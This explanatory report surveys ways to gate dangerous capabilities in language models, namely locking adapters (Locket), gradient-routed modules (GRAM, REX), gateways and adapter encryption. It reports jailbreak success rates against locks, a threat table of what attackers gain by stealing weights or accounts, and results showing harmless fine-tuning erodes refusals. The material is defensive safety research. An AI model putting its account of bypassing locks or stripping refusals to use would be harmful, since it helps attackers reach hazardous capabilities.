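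The developer trains each locking adapter separately, with the base model frozen. To lock maths, for example, training pairs each maths problem with a fixed refusal and with a correct answer. A model trained only on these pairs might still answer a disguised request. The researchers therefore use latent adversarial training, which simulates a successful jailbreak inside the network:

1. For each problem, a search finds a small change δ to the model's internal activations that pushes it as far as possible towards answering. A fixed limit on the size of δ keeps the change small.
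2. With δ still in place, training adjusts the adapter so that the model refuses anyway.

For a problem x, the second step minimises

−log p(refusal | x, δ) − log[1 − p(answer | x, δ)]

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each response. Training also includes ordinary conversations, and penalises the adapter for changing the model's predictions on them.

When a customer logs in, the server looks up which features the account includes, adds together the locking adapters for all the others, and attaches the sum to the base model. A customer who has paid only for general knowledge would get the locking adapters for maths, database queries and summarising.

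Simply summing the locking adapters made the models refuse almost everything, including features that the customer had paid for. Some outputs just repeated "Sorry, sorry". Each locking adapter pushes the model towards refusal in a similar way, so their effects add up.

### Scaling back the sum

He and colleagues limit the push by using the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any input. At each layer of the network, they find the largest spectral norm of any single locking adapter and multiply it by a number τ between 0 and 1:

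threshold = τ × largest single-adapter norm

If the norm of the summed adapters exceeds the threshold, the server multiplies the sum by threshold / norm, so the sum's norm never exceeds that of the strongest single adapter.

Suppose that each of three adapters pushes with strength 2 along a shared refusal direction and with strength 1 along a direction of its own. In this simplified case, the spectral norm is the largest number in each row:

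| | Shared refusal | Maths only | Database only | Summary only | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths adapter | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Database adapter | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Summary adapter | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Sum after scaling, τ = 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.6 |

The threshold is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the server multiplies the sum by 1.6 / 6 ≈ 0.27. The shared push falls from three times a single adapter's strength to 0.8 times, and a general-knowledge question no longer triggers it. But the parts that recognise maths, database queries and summaries also shrink to about a quarter of their original strength. As a developer adds more locks, this scaling could eventually make each one too weak.

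In the experiments, the scaling worked well for up to four features. On a 7-billion-weight maths model, seven of eight existing merging methods eliminated nearly all performance on the unlocked feature. The eighth preserved it but failed to lock the rest properly. Locket reduced accuracy on locked features to zero and kept unlocked ones close to their original level. On the general-purpose Llama 3 model, the worst side effect came from locking general knowledge, which cut the maths score from 0.28 to as low as 0.21. The two features overlap because the general-knowledge test includes maths questions.

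The locks became less reliable when He and colleagues added subjects such as law, history and psychology. With seven features locked, the maths model still scored 0.10 on law, compared with 0.35 before locking. If its accuracy on the questions it answered was unchanged, it was still answering more than a quarter of the law questions. The researchers attribute this leak to overlap between subjects. The scaling may also have contributed, since it weakens every part of the sum. The leak disappeared when they locked all eight features, which left no unlocked feature to protect from over-refusal.

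The method also needs more tuning than the one-adapter-per-feature design suggests. He et al. chose τ separately for each model and combination of locks, with values from 0.45 to 0.9. They used samples from the test sets to choose these values, so the results may be slightly better than they would be on new questions. A developer with many access profiles would have to repeat the tuning for each one.

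### Locket under attack

The same attack programs that defeated the password locks did much worse against Locket. The strongest program got past it on 3% to 5% of requests, even though the attacker again had a copy of the locked model to practise on. Training against simulated jailbreaks plausibly explains the improvement.

As in the tests of password locks, He and colleagues counted useless answers as successes but would have missed a response that apologised before giving the answer. Even if the 5% figure is accurate, an attacker could get answers to about one question in 20. That is tolerable for a company selling maths help, but could be too much for a developer withholding instructions for a weapon.

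A bigger gap is that He and colleagues attacked only models with a single lock. They argue that this is the worst case, because a prompt that gets past one lock should also work when the model has others. But the server scales down combined adapters to prevent over-refusal, so each lock may be weaker in combination than alone. Most customers would lack several features, so they would use the untested combinations.

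Locket does not protect a stolen base model, because the thief can leave off the adapters. It assumes that attackers can reach the model only through the developer's service. In that setting, it rejects filters partly because a developer would need to train classifiers for many combinations of features. This objection is unconvincing, since the developer could train one classifier per feature and ignore its result for customers who have paid for that feature. The better argument for Locket is that it held up under strong jailbreaks, though the researchers did not test whether a good filter would have done as well.

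### Serving many adapters

*EdgeLoRA* (2025), a system for serving many customers from one base model on small devices, maintained similar throughput in tests as the number of adapters grew. In measurements by He and colleagues, attaching an adapter took about one second and detaching it took 0.02 seconds. The server does this once per login, so it did not slow down individual answers.

Locket attaches an adapter by changing the base model's weights, so customers with different locks can't share a copy of the model at the same time. A busy service would have to keep the adapters separate from the base model's weights or run a copy of the model for each profile in use.

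A service can choose adapters by relevance, by permission, or by both. EdgeLoRA's router sends each prompt to the adapter most likely to answer it well, which raises accuracy but gives no protection. *Adaptive Minds*, which uses a similar router, warns that such a router could choose between an adapter that detects personal information and one that generates it. Its developers released only the detection adapters and recommended access controls.

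Permission checks therefore belong in a gateway, a program outside the model that handles each request first. For the testing firm, the gateway would confirm the account, look up its access profile and discard every adapter that the profile excludes. The router would then choose among the rest. Nothing in the prompt could bring back a discarded adapter, even if the user got the router to classify the question as virology.

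*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* uses a small learned gating module to make part of this decision. Each access group's adapter, which might reveal or mask sensitive details, has a special token derived from the organisation's key. The module learns to recognise the token and selects the matching adapter. A learned module can make mistakes that a table lookup would not, so the lookup is safer when the server already knows who the user is. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* argues more generally that defences such as output filters are "fundamentally probabilistic" and that only a deterministic check can reliably stop leaks.

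The gateway should also fail safely when it can't confirm a user's permission. If the adapters supply the restricted knowledge, it can serve the base model without them. With Locket, the base model without adapters is the unlocked one, so the gateway has to refuse the request.

### Guarding the adapter file

If an adapter supplies the restricted capability, a developer cannot recall a stolen copy, just as it cannot recall a leaked key. El Feghali and colleagues object that distributing adapters securely becomes impractical as the number of tiers and the size of the model grow. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) warns that people could use adapters to spread harmful content and recommends auditing the adapters.

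The simplest precaution is never to give users the adapter file. The vaccine laboratory would send its questions to the developer's server and receive only answers. This doesn't work if the laboratory can't let its data leave a particular cloud service. The adapter would then have to run there, and the service's operator might be able to copy it.

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a system for this situation. Intel TDX is a processor feature that isolates a virtual machine from the operator of the computer it runs on. The base model is public, but the adapter and its decryption key belong to a separate owner. Before releasing the key, the owner can check an attestation, which is evidence from the hardware that the isolated machine is running software both sides have approved. The system hides the adapter from the laboratory and the laboratory's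 questions from the adapter's owner.

The design assumes that an attacker may control the host computer, its storage and the network, and may try to redirect the key to another machine. It relies on Intel's hardware and the approved software being sound. It restricts only who can read the adapter, so a malicious approved user could still query it.

*LoREnc* (2026) protects an adapter file by splitting its weights into an encrypted adapter and a set of restoration keys for authorised users. The unprotected adapter also contains information needed to restore the protected base model, so a leak could compromise both the adapter and the base model. An authorised user could still leak the restoration keys.

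### How close the tests come to dangerous capabilities

Of these tests, WMDP is the closest to frontier-risk content. Its questions cover hazardous fields, but choosing the right answer from a list is much easier than planning an experiment or developing an exploit. Jayaraman and colleagues also used WMDP questions to train adapters for ordinary base models, which may already have known many of the answers. They did not test whether someone without the adapter could recover the knowledge through fine-tuning.

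The other experiments are less directly relevant to restricted capabilities. AdapterSwap used ordinary web pages, and Locket used school and university subjects, database queries and summaries. Nearly all the models had between 7 and 9 billion weights. Locket also tested a 70-billion-weight model, on which up to three locks still held, but it reported attacks only on the smaller models.

Locket's main tests also used features that are easier to separate than many restricted capabilities. A request to summarise a conversation looks very different from a maths problem, so an adapter can block one without affecting the other. Writing an exploit and debugging a program have much more in common, as Anthropic found when its classifier for Fable 5 began to flag ordinary coding. The leaks and side effects that Locket found between overlapping academic subjects are probably a better guide to how adapters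 would perform on such closely related tasks.

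## Building separable capabilities in during pretraining

An adapter that supplies knowledge of virology restricts access to it effectively only if the base model hasn't already learned virology. That depends mostly on pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. A developer can leave virology out of this text, or include it and steer what the model learns about it into weights that a server can switch off.

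### Data filtering and its cost

Researchers usually compare other ways of removing a capability with data filtering, in which the developer removes any training text that a classifier flags. Some developers of biological models already filter their data. The training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, leaves out viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells), according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

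A model trained on filtered data is hard to retrain for misuse because it has no hidden ability to bring back. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that suppression in filtered models with 6.9 billion weights stayed robust through up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning. Earlier defences for models with published weights had withstood fine-tuning on only dozens or hundreds of examples.

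The classifier misses some hazardous text and flags some harmless text. The one from *Deep Ignorance* missed 2% of the hazardous biology text, and 56% of what it flagged was harmless. It removed over 8% of the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports a better trade-off from removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. It still describes filtering as a blunt instrument, because the classifier flags text related to a dangerous subject even when that text wouldn't make a model more dangerous.

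The main problem for differentiated access is still the cost of training a separate model for each profile. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives this cost as the reason to look for another method.

### Steering what each weight learns

After each batch of text, the training software computes a gradient, which lists how each weight should change to improve the model's predictions on that batch. Normally every weight changes, so knowledge from a virology paper can end up anywhere in the network. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to block parts of the gradient according to the type of text. If virology papers can change only certain weights, knowledge of virology should collect in those weights, and the developer can delete them later.

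Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, refined this into selective gradient masking. They reserved a small slice of the network for biology, consisting of one attention head out of 32 and 64 neurons out of 4,096 in each layer. They then trained the model by three rules:

- On text labelled as biology, only the reserved slice learns.
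- On a sample of text labelled as something else, the slice is off, so the other weights learn to work without it.
- On the remaining text, the whole network learns as usual.

Setting the slice to zero gives a model for the public, and keeping it gives one for approved users.

The test used models with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. It compared the masked model with two others, one trained with a weak filter that dropped articles labelled as biology, and one with a strict filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general knowledge, the masked model was worse at predicting biology than either filtered model. It kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model, and learned less biology from them than the weakly filtered one. Training the masked model took about 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same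 level of general knowledge.

They also measured how much fine-tuning each model needed to become as good at biology as a model trained on everything. One model had gone through unlearning, which is further training to remove a capability from a finished model. The method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activations when the model reads the unwanted material.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
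|---|---|---|
| RMU unlearning | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The masked model may resist relearning partly because it is slightly worse in general, and a weaker model has more to relearn. To control for this, Shilov and colleagues compared it with an undertrained model that used the weak filter, and the two relearned biology at about the same rate. Masking therefore seems about as durable as filtering, and far more durable than unlearning.

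### How GRAM works

Selective gradient masking gives two profiles, but a developer with both a hospital and a vaccine laboratory to serve needs more. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues published GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, which handles several capabilities in one training run. GRAM changes the MLP block, the part of each layer that contains its ordinary neurons. It keeps a large core block and adds a small module for each restricted capability. For an input h, the layer's output is

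output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

E₁ is the core block, which is always on. Every other E is a module with a switch m, which is 1 when the module is on and 0 when it is off. If E₂ is the virology module and m₂ is 0, E₂ contributes nothing to the answer, whatever the user types.

The labels on the text determine what is on during training and what learns. In the main experiment, the rules were:

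| Text in the batch | Parts switched on | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General | The core, plus one random module 20% of the time | Everything that is on |
| Restricted, such as virology | The core and the virology module | The virology module every time, and the core half the time |

The core here is everything outside the modules, including the attention heads. The developer lets the core learn from virology papers because they also teach general skills, such as reading scientific English, and can set how often it learns from them. The developer also turns on random modules during some general text so that the core adapts to their presence.

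The server applies a profile by switching modules on or off. The vaccine laboratory would have virology on and cybersecurity off, and the hospital's testing firm would have the reverse. A developer who wants to publish the weights can delete the modules first.

The switch can also take a value between 0 and 1. When Roland and colleagues raised it gradually, the model steadily improved in that module's field while its general performance stayed the same. This could allow partial access, but a partly enabled module would presumably be worse at the whole field, including the harmless parts.

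### The compute ratio

The results need a measure that works across subjects and model sizes. Language models have a loss, a number for how badly they predict text, but the same difference in loss can take very different amounts of training to close. Roland and colleagues therefore convert each loss into training time. They train a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size that learns from all the text, and record its loss as it trains. Then

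compute ratio = steps the baseline took to reach the tested model's loss / steps the baseline took to reach its own final loss

Suppose the baseline trains for 20,000 steps, and a GRAM model with its virology module off predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did at step 12,000. The GRAM model's compute ratio for virology is then 12,000 / 20,000 = 0.60. A model that matches the finished baseline scores 1, and a better one scores above 1.

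To read off the steps, the researchers fit a curve to the baseline's progress:

loss after s steps = A × (s + s₀)^(−α)

A, s₀ and α are numbers chosen to fit the data. The curve flattens as training goes on, so a large gap in the ratio can correspond to a small gap in loss. If α were 0.1 and s₀ were zero, a ratio of 0.60 would mean a loss only about 5% higher than the baseline's (0.6^(−0.1) ≈ 1.05).

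Some of the baseline's early progress on virology papers came from learning English, which every model needs, so a ratio of 0.60 doesn't mean that the model knows 60% of the virology. The ratio is good for comparing methods, but it doesn't measure whether a user could get a working laboratory protocol from the model.

### A test on children's stories

Roland and colleagues first tried GRAM by training models with 26 million weights on two million computer-generated children's stories covering 48 topics. They treated four of the topics, including alien encounters, as restricted. One test story began with a boy who wakes to a whirring noise outside. The model continued it with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off.

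The table gives compute ratios. Lower numbers are better in the last two columns, and the last column shows how much capability an attacker recovered by fine-tuning.

| Method | General stories | Allowed topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA on a filtered base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
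| Full fine-tuning of a filtered base | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results are very close to those of filtering in every column. LoRA seems to remove topics better, but its models were worse at general stories, which probably explains part of the difference. MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains the model to make its predictions on restricted text as uncertain as possible, lost nearly all its effect after fine-tuning.

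The stories also made it easy to vary GRAM's settings. When the core never learned from restricted stories, GRAM scored 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on removed topics. When it always learned from them, the scores rose to 0.97 and 0.89. A developer therefore has to trade off how well the public model performs in general against how completely it removes the restricted topics.

How often to turn on a random module during general batches is a similar choice. When none was ever on, the core scored 0.98 alone but 0.87 with a module on, so approved users would have had a worse general model than the public. When one was on for every general batch, the core came to depend on the modules and scored only 0.79 alone.

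### The experiment with dual-use subjects

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and text closer to real restricted capabilities. The general text contained about 16 billion tokens, mostly from educational web pages and code. The restricted text contained 160 million tokens, about 40 million for each of four domains: virology papers, cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics papers, and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a specialised codebase. The general text also included ordinary scientific papers, so that a model could learn the format of a paper without the virology module.

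The researchers compared GRAM with four other ways to provide five profiles, one with general knowledge only and four that each add a single domain:

- Filtering trained five models from scratch.
- LoRA trained one base model on general text only and added an adapter for each domain.
- Full fine-tuning started from the same kind of base but made a separate copy of the model for each domain.
- MaxEnt started from a model trained on everything and removed the unwanted domains for each profile.

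Filtering took five times as much training compute as any other method. Filtering, full fine-tuning and MaxEnt left the developer with five full models to store and serve.

GRAM and LoRA both performed about as well as filtering on general text and allowed domains, and about as badly on removed domains. With the virology part switched on, the virology ratio was about 0.98 in GRAM and 0.95 in LoRA. Full fine-tuning did similarly well but required the extra models.

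The attacker in this experiment had a fixed sample of only 512 passages from each removed domain and could train on it up to 200 times. GRAM, LoRA and filtering all held up well. MaxEnt looked effective before the attack, but the attack undid most of the removal.

The LoRA result matters for adapter-based systems because it shows that an adapter can hold a domain the base model has never seen. But the conditions favoured LoRA. Each domain had little text, and the model trained on it only once, so the adapters had little to store. The adapters were also large, with a rank of about 128 and as many weights as a GRAM module. Roland and colleagues warn that LoRA may not keep up in longer fine-tuning.

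In a smaller test, they built GRAM's modules out of LoRA matrices and built adapters out of ordinary neurons. The training method affected the results, while the structure made little difference. Modules and adapters therefore differ mainly in when they are trained and whether the core is trained with them.

The cybersecurity domain consisted of research papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, so it is further from the hospital's needs than its name suggests. The experiment shows that GRAM can make a model worse at predicting such papers. But the general text included plenty of ordinary code, and nobody tested whether the same model could still write an exploit.

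### Turning on several capabilities at once

Separately trained adapters tend to interfere with each other, as Locket and the tests of merged adapters showed. This also happened when Roland and colleagues turned on all four LoRA adapters, and performance fell in every category compared with using the virology adapter alone. With all four GRAM modules on, performance on virology stayed as good as before.

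This is GRAM's clearest advantage for access profiles, because four modules that combine freely give all 16 profiles from one training run. The modules work together even though they were never all on at once during training. The researchers don't know why GRAM combines capabilities better than LoRA, and the published results cover only six of the 16 profiles: no modules, each module alone, and all four together. Pairs such as virology and cybersecurity would probably work too, but a developer should test each profile before offering it.

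Using more modules weakens the separation slightly. In the story experiment, increasing the number of restricted topics from 4 to 20 raised the ratio for removed topics from about 0.65 to 0.74, while the ratio for allowed topics stayed at about 0.9. The total amount of restricted text stayed the same, so each module had less to learn from.

### When labels are missing

All these results depend on the developer knowing which text is virology. In practice, a classifier misses some of it, and useful virology passages also appear in documents about other subjects. Roland and colleagues therefore trained models again, this time with 400 million weights and with the labels removed from half of the training text. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled half as general text. GRAM trained on it with every module switched on and all weights being updated.

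With all the restricted domains switched off, the compute ratio for those domains was:

- 0.60 for GRAM
- 0.85 for filtering
- 0.85 for LoRA

GRAM scored slightly lower than partly labelled filtering on general text, with 0.96 against 0.99.

GRAM's better result here is surprising because nothing stops the core from learning virology from unlabelled papers. The likely explanation is an effect called absorption. Once labelled papers have made a module good at virology, an unlabelled virology paper activates that module strongly, so most of the learning happens there. The module predicts the paper's text well, which leaves less error for the core to correct.

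Shilov and colleagues found direct evidence of this in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove. Unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the weights reserved for Spanish. They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the other weights. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabelled, and after the reserved weights were removed, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leak was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%. With filtering, it would have been 100%, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

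Both experiments removed labels at random, which is easier to handle than the errors a real classifier would probably make. A classifier is more likely to miss the same kind of text repeatedly, such as exploit techniques in a debugging guide. If none of that text has a label, no module learns to absorb it. Roland and colleagues list errors of this kind as an open question.

### Larger models

Frontier models are far larger than any of these, so it matters how the results change with size. Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and increased the amount of training text with model size. They compared GRAM, LoRA and filtering on one profile, general knowledge plus virology.

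General knowledge and virology stayed near the baseline at every size. The removed domains fell further behind as the models grew, and fine-tuning recovered less of them. GRAM and LoRA followed filtering closely throughout. The gap may have widened because small models mostly learn general language, which they can get from any text, while large models also learn specialised content, which they can get only from the restricted text.

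This trend can mislead because the compute ratio compares each model with a baseline of the same size, and both get better as they grow. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that bigger models are still better at the removed domains in absolute terms. A developer therefore can't assume that a falling ratio will keep a model below a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to give useful advice on growing a virus.

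The attacker's sample also stayed at roughly 524,000 tokens as the models grew. That was about 22% of the restricted text for each domain at the smallest model size, but only 0.2% at the largest. Some of the growing resistance therefore comes from the attacker having a smaller share of the restricted text.

The evidence is weakest for the largest models. For each method, the researchers trained three models at each of the smaller sizes but only one at 2 billion weights and one at 5 billion, so they can't tell how much those results would vary. GRAM's virology score at 5 billion was also higher than expected from the trend, which they traced to a software change. At the smaller sizes, the way the software combined small batches into each training step had weakened what the modules learned, and the researchers had compensated by showing GRAM three or four times as much restricted text. At 5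 billion they fixed the software but kept the extra text.

A check at 200 million weights supports this explanation. The same fix raised the score on allowed domains from 0.75 to 1.11 but barely changed the score on removed domains, which went from 0.70 to 0.69. The odd result is therefore not evidence that the lock failed, but it does mean that the largest GRAM model was trained under different conditions from the others.

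Nobody has published a test of GRAM at frontier scale. Anthropic says it hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues say that using it in production would take significant work and add complexity that developers might prefer to avoid. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* also raises the possibility that the trend reverses, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses.

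### Other designs

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) describe a similar method, developed at about the same time but meant for removing a single document on request. They object that strict separation stops a model from learning what several sources have in common. Their model has shared neurons that learn from every source. Each layer also has 8,000 "sink" neurons, and each source uses its own random set of 100. Information that appears in only one source tends to collect in that source's sink neurons.

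Researchers trained a model with a billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles, treating each article as a source. Switching off an article's sinks removed most facts that appeared only there and kept facts that other articles shared. This is ideal for copyright but would be a problem for virology, where the most important facts appear in many papers and would survive the removal of any one of them. A developer would have to treat the whole field as a single source. In a test that treated the Harry Potter books as a single source, the removal resisted a relearning attack that undid ordinary unlearning in fewer than 10 steps.

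These methods all require training a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to add removable parts to a finished model. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. It has four main steps:

1. It copies the eight experts in each layer that hazardous text uses most, compared with ordinary text, and weakens the originals.
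2. It continues training so that hazardous text changes only the copies and ordinary text changes only the original experts. The router learns to send each type of text to the right place.
3. It removes the copies and cleans up what is left with a light round of RMU unlearning.
4. It puts the copies back for approved users and leaves them out for everyone else.

The researchers tested three open-weight models with WMDP, the multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, where guessing scores 25%. They made separate biology and cybersecurity versions of each model. The results for Qwen3.5, which has 35 billion weights, were:

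| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU, biology version | WMDP cyber | MMLU, cyber version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% | 57.6% | 82.4% |
| For approved users | 80.8% | 80.1% | 46.5% | 81.4% |
| For the public | 32.4% | 77.2% | 28.2% | 80.7% |

REX separated biology well. In cybersecurity, the model scored 11 points lower for approved users than the original model did, so REX partly destroyed the capability it was meant to set aside. The hospital's testers would have been better off with the original.

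REX also relies more on unlearning than its design suggests. In the biology version of another model, Intern-S2, removing the copied experts lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%. The RMU clean-up then lowered it to 29.6%.

### What later training does to the separation

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, refuse some requests and use tools. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation. A chat model trained to answer biology questions might learn some biology in its core.

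Jin and colleagues provide some of the first evidence. They fine-tuned their models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions that excluded life-science material. On WMDP biology, the public version of Qwen3.5 rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while a version that had only gone through RMU unlearning rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's score. REX was less effective on Intern-S2, which rose from 29.6% to 55.0%, so ordinary training restored a good part of what the method had removed.

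These figures describe training by the developer, so the comparison with RMU doesn't show how well a published REX model would resist an attacker. During the fine-tuning, the REX model still had its removable experts attached. These could absorb whatever biology it relearned, and the researchers removed them afterwards. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so anything they teach it goes into the remaining weights.

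The WMDP scores also provide evidence that two other studies lack. Roland and colleagues measured only loss, which usually predicts performance on tasks but may miss something important. Shilov and colleagues used loss too, because their models were too small to get meaningful scores on a test like WMDP. Even a low WMDP score is incomplete evidence, since a model could fail the questions and still help someone fix a problem in the laboratory.

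### Knowledge that doesn't separate cleanly

When Roland and colleagues turned off a module, specialised terms such as "latency" and "viral" became harder to predict in a sentence about a herpes virus, but the ordinary words around them were about as easy to predict as before. A developer would hope for this result in a field with its own facts and vocabulary. Exploit writing would be harder to separate because it overlaps so much with ordinary coding.

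Even in biology, the removal affects neighbouring subjects. When Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology, 57% to 75% of the drop in MMLU score came from ten biology and health subjects that make up 15% of the questions. The hospital's doctors might notice the loss if they used the public version. They could ask for access to the removed experts, but then they would get the hazardous knowledge along with the medicine. Roland and colleagues concede that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate a dangerous capability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

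Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable as filtering to someone who pastes the missing knowledge into the prompt. On LessWrong, a forum where Roland and colleagues shared their work, one reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could work out what they hadn't learned. Someone replied that it would, because the user would first have to give the model a large amount of virology, which costs more and gives the developer a chance to notice. The developer can notice only if it sees the prompts, so this defence protects a model on the developer's servers but not one that people run on their own machines.

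## How the risks of adapters and base-model guardrails compare

Unlocking a capability with an adapter is safer than keeping it in the base model behind guardrails if the adapter supplies something the base model never learned. An adapter that only stops the model from refusing gives little extra protection, because the ability stays in the model that everyone uses. Training that removes one kind of refusal may also weaken others.

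### What an attacker gets

In the table, the developer runs the model on its own servers and wants to unlock exploit writing only for the hospital's testing firm. The configuration file is whatever the developer stores to produce the approved version, such as a list of settings, a second model, a key or an adapter. The base weights are the weights of the model the public uses. Each entry describes what an attacker would gain if the attack succeeded, regardless of how hard the attack is.

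| Configuration | Ordinary user talks the model round | Approved account stolen | Configuration file stolen | Base weights stolen | Approved configuration served to a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed filters | Full ability | Whatever the model doesn't refuse | Almost nothing | Full ability, after training away the refusals | Whatever the model doesn't refuse |
| Permissive variant | Full ability | Full ability | Full ability, because the file is a complete model | Full ability, after training away the refusals | Full ability |
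| Key: password in the prompt | Full ability | Full ability | Nothing if the server removes passwords that users type, otherwise full ability | Full ability, after a little training | Full ability |
| Key: rearranged weights | Probably nothing | Full ability | Nothing without the base weights | Probably nothing without the key | Full ability |
| Adapter that removes refusals | Full ability | Full ability | Nothing without the base weights | Full ability, after training away the refusals | Full ability |
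| Adapter that supplies knowledge | Only what general coding skill allows | Full ability | Nothing without the base weights | General coding skill, plus whatever the thief can teach the model | Full ability |
| Separable module | Only what general coding skill allows | Full ability | Nothing without the base weights | The same as for a knowledge-supplying adapter, if the modules are stored elsewhere | Full ability |

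In nearly every design where the base model has the restricted ability, an ordinary user who persuades the model to comply gets the full ability, and so does someone who steals the base weights. An adapter that removes refusals protects against these two attackers no better than a permissive variant does. An adapter that supplies the knowledge and a separable module, which isn't an adapter, both protect much better because the public model lacks that knowledge.

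The key that rearranges the weights is a partial exception, but El Feghali and colleagues have tested it only on small models and harmless skills.

A stolen account is dangerous in every design, and so is a server error that gives a stranger the approved configuration. Relaxed filters are slightly safer in both cases because the model's own refusals remain.

The opposite mistake, giving the firm the public configuration, can also do harm. If the model refuses, the testers can at least tell that something is wrong. But a model without its knowledge-supplying adapter may try to write the exploit and fail. The testers could then conclude that the flaw is harmless and advise the hospital not to patch it. The gateway should therefore show users which configuration they are using.

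Using an adapter matters most if someone steals the configuration file. A stolen permissive variant works immediately, while a stolen adapter does nothing without the base weights. If the developer stores the adapter and the base weights separately, a thief has to break in twice. This advantage disappears if the base weights are public.

A developer should therefore decide first whether the base model will have the capability at all, and only then whether to use an adapter.

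### What a thief can teach the model

A base model that lacks a capability gives less protection against someone who has its weights than against someone who can only chat with it. The developer makes the adapter by training the base model on restricted text, and a thief who has the weights and that text can do the same.

Roland and colleagues trained their adapter on only about 40 million tokens of virology papers from Europe PMC, a public repository. If an adapter is trained only on published science, a thief who has the base weights doesn't need to steal it, because they can train a similar one from the same papers.

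Such a thief may still have a lot of work to do. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 305 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning, so a model may need much less training to predict papers well than to give dangerous advice. A larger model also needs more text and more expensive hardware. The protection is stronger if the adapter contains material that the thief can't get elsewhere, such as unpublished laboratory results.

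### If the base model already has the capability

The best options in the table may be unavailable. Frontier models probably already have the most sensitive cyber abilities, since OpenAI's general model Astra writes working exploits. Attaching an adapter to a finished model doesn't remove them, so the developer would have to train a new base model without them.

Leaving out the relevant text could also make that model less useful. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) warns that removing all dual-use material "would severely degrade model usefulness" in science, medicine and security. The Forum says developers rely more on safeguards they add later, which they can implement and assess more reliably.

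The Forum represents the companies that would have to pay for filtering, and it gives no figures for the lost usefulness. Its warning also concerns removing all dual-use material, whereas a developer could remove much less. In Roland and colleagues' main experiment, filtered models reached a compute ratio of 0.99 on general text, so they lost almost nothing there, but the restricted text was only about 1% the size of the general text.

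The objection is much stronger for exploit writing, which overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, than for advanced virology. A developer could reasonably keep exploit writing in the base model behind guardrails and supply advanced virology through an adapter or module.

### When harmless training weakens refusals

Relaxing a filter leaves the model unchanged, but permissive variants and adapters come from further training, which can weaken refusals in other fields.

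Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that even harmless training could weaken refusals. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model on ordinary instruction datasets, then gave the models 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5. After one pass through the Alpaca dataset, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2.

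The damage was uneven across categories. In Qi and colleagues' examples, malware and fraud were consistently among the categories that weakened most. A developer who tests only the average across categories could miss a large loss in one of them.

Adding examples of refusals to the training data helped only partly. Mixing 250 such examples into Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, so adding more did not return the model to its rate before fine-tuning.

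These models are now old, and Qi and colleagues changed all of Llama's weights in their main tests. Later results for LoRA disagree sharply. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), LoRA training on harmless data raised the share of harmful requests that a Llama model with 3 billion weights refused from 82% to 95%. *Skin-Deep* (2026) tested seven models with between 3 and 14 billion weights, and after LoRA training on 25 harmless examples, every model complied with at least 96% of harmful requests. One model complied with none of the requests after five examples and all of them after ten.

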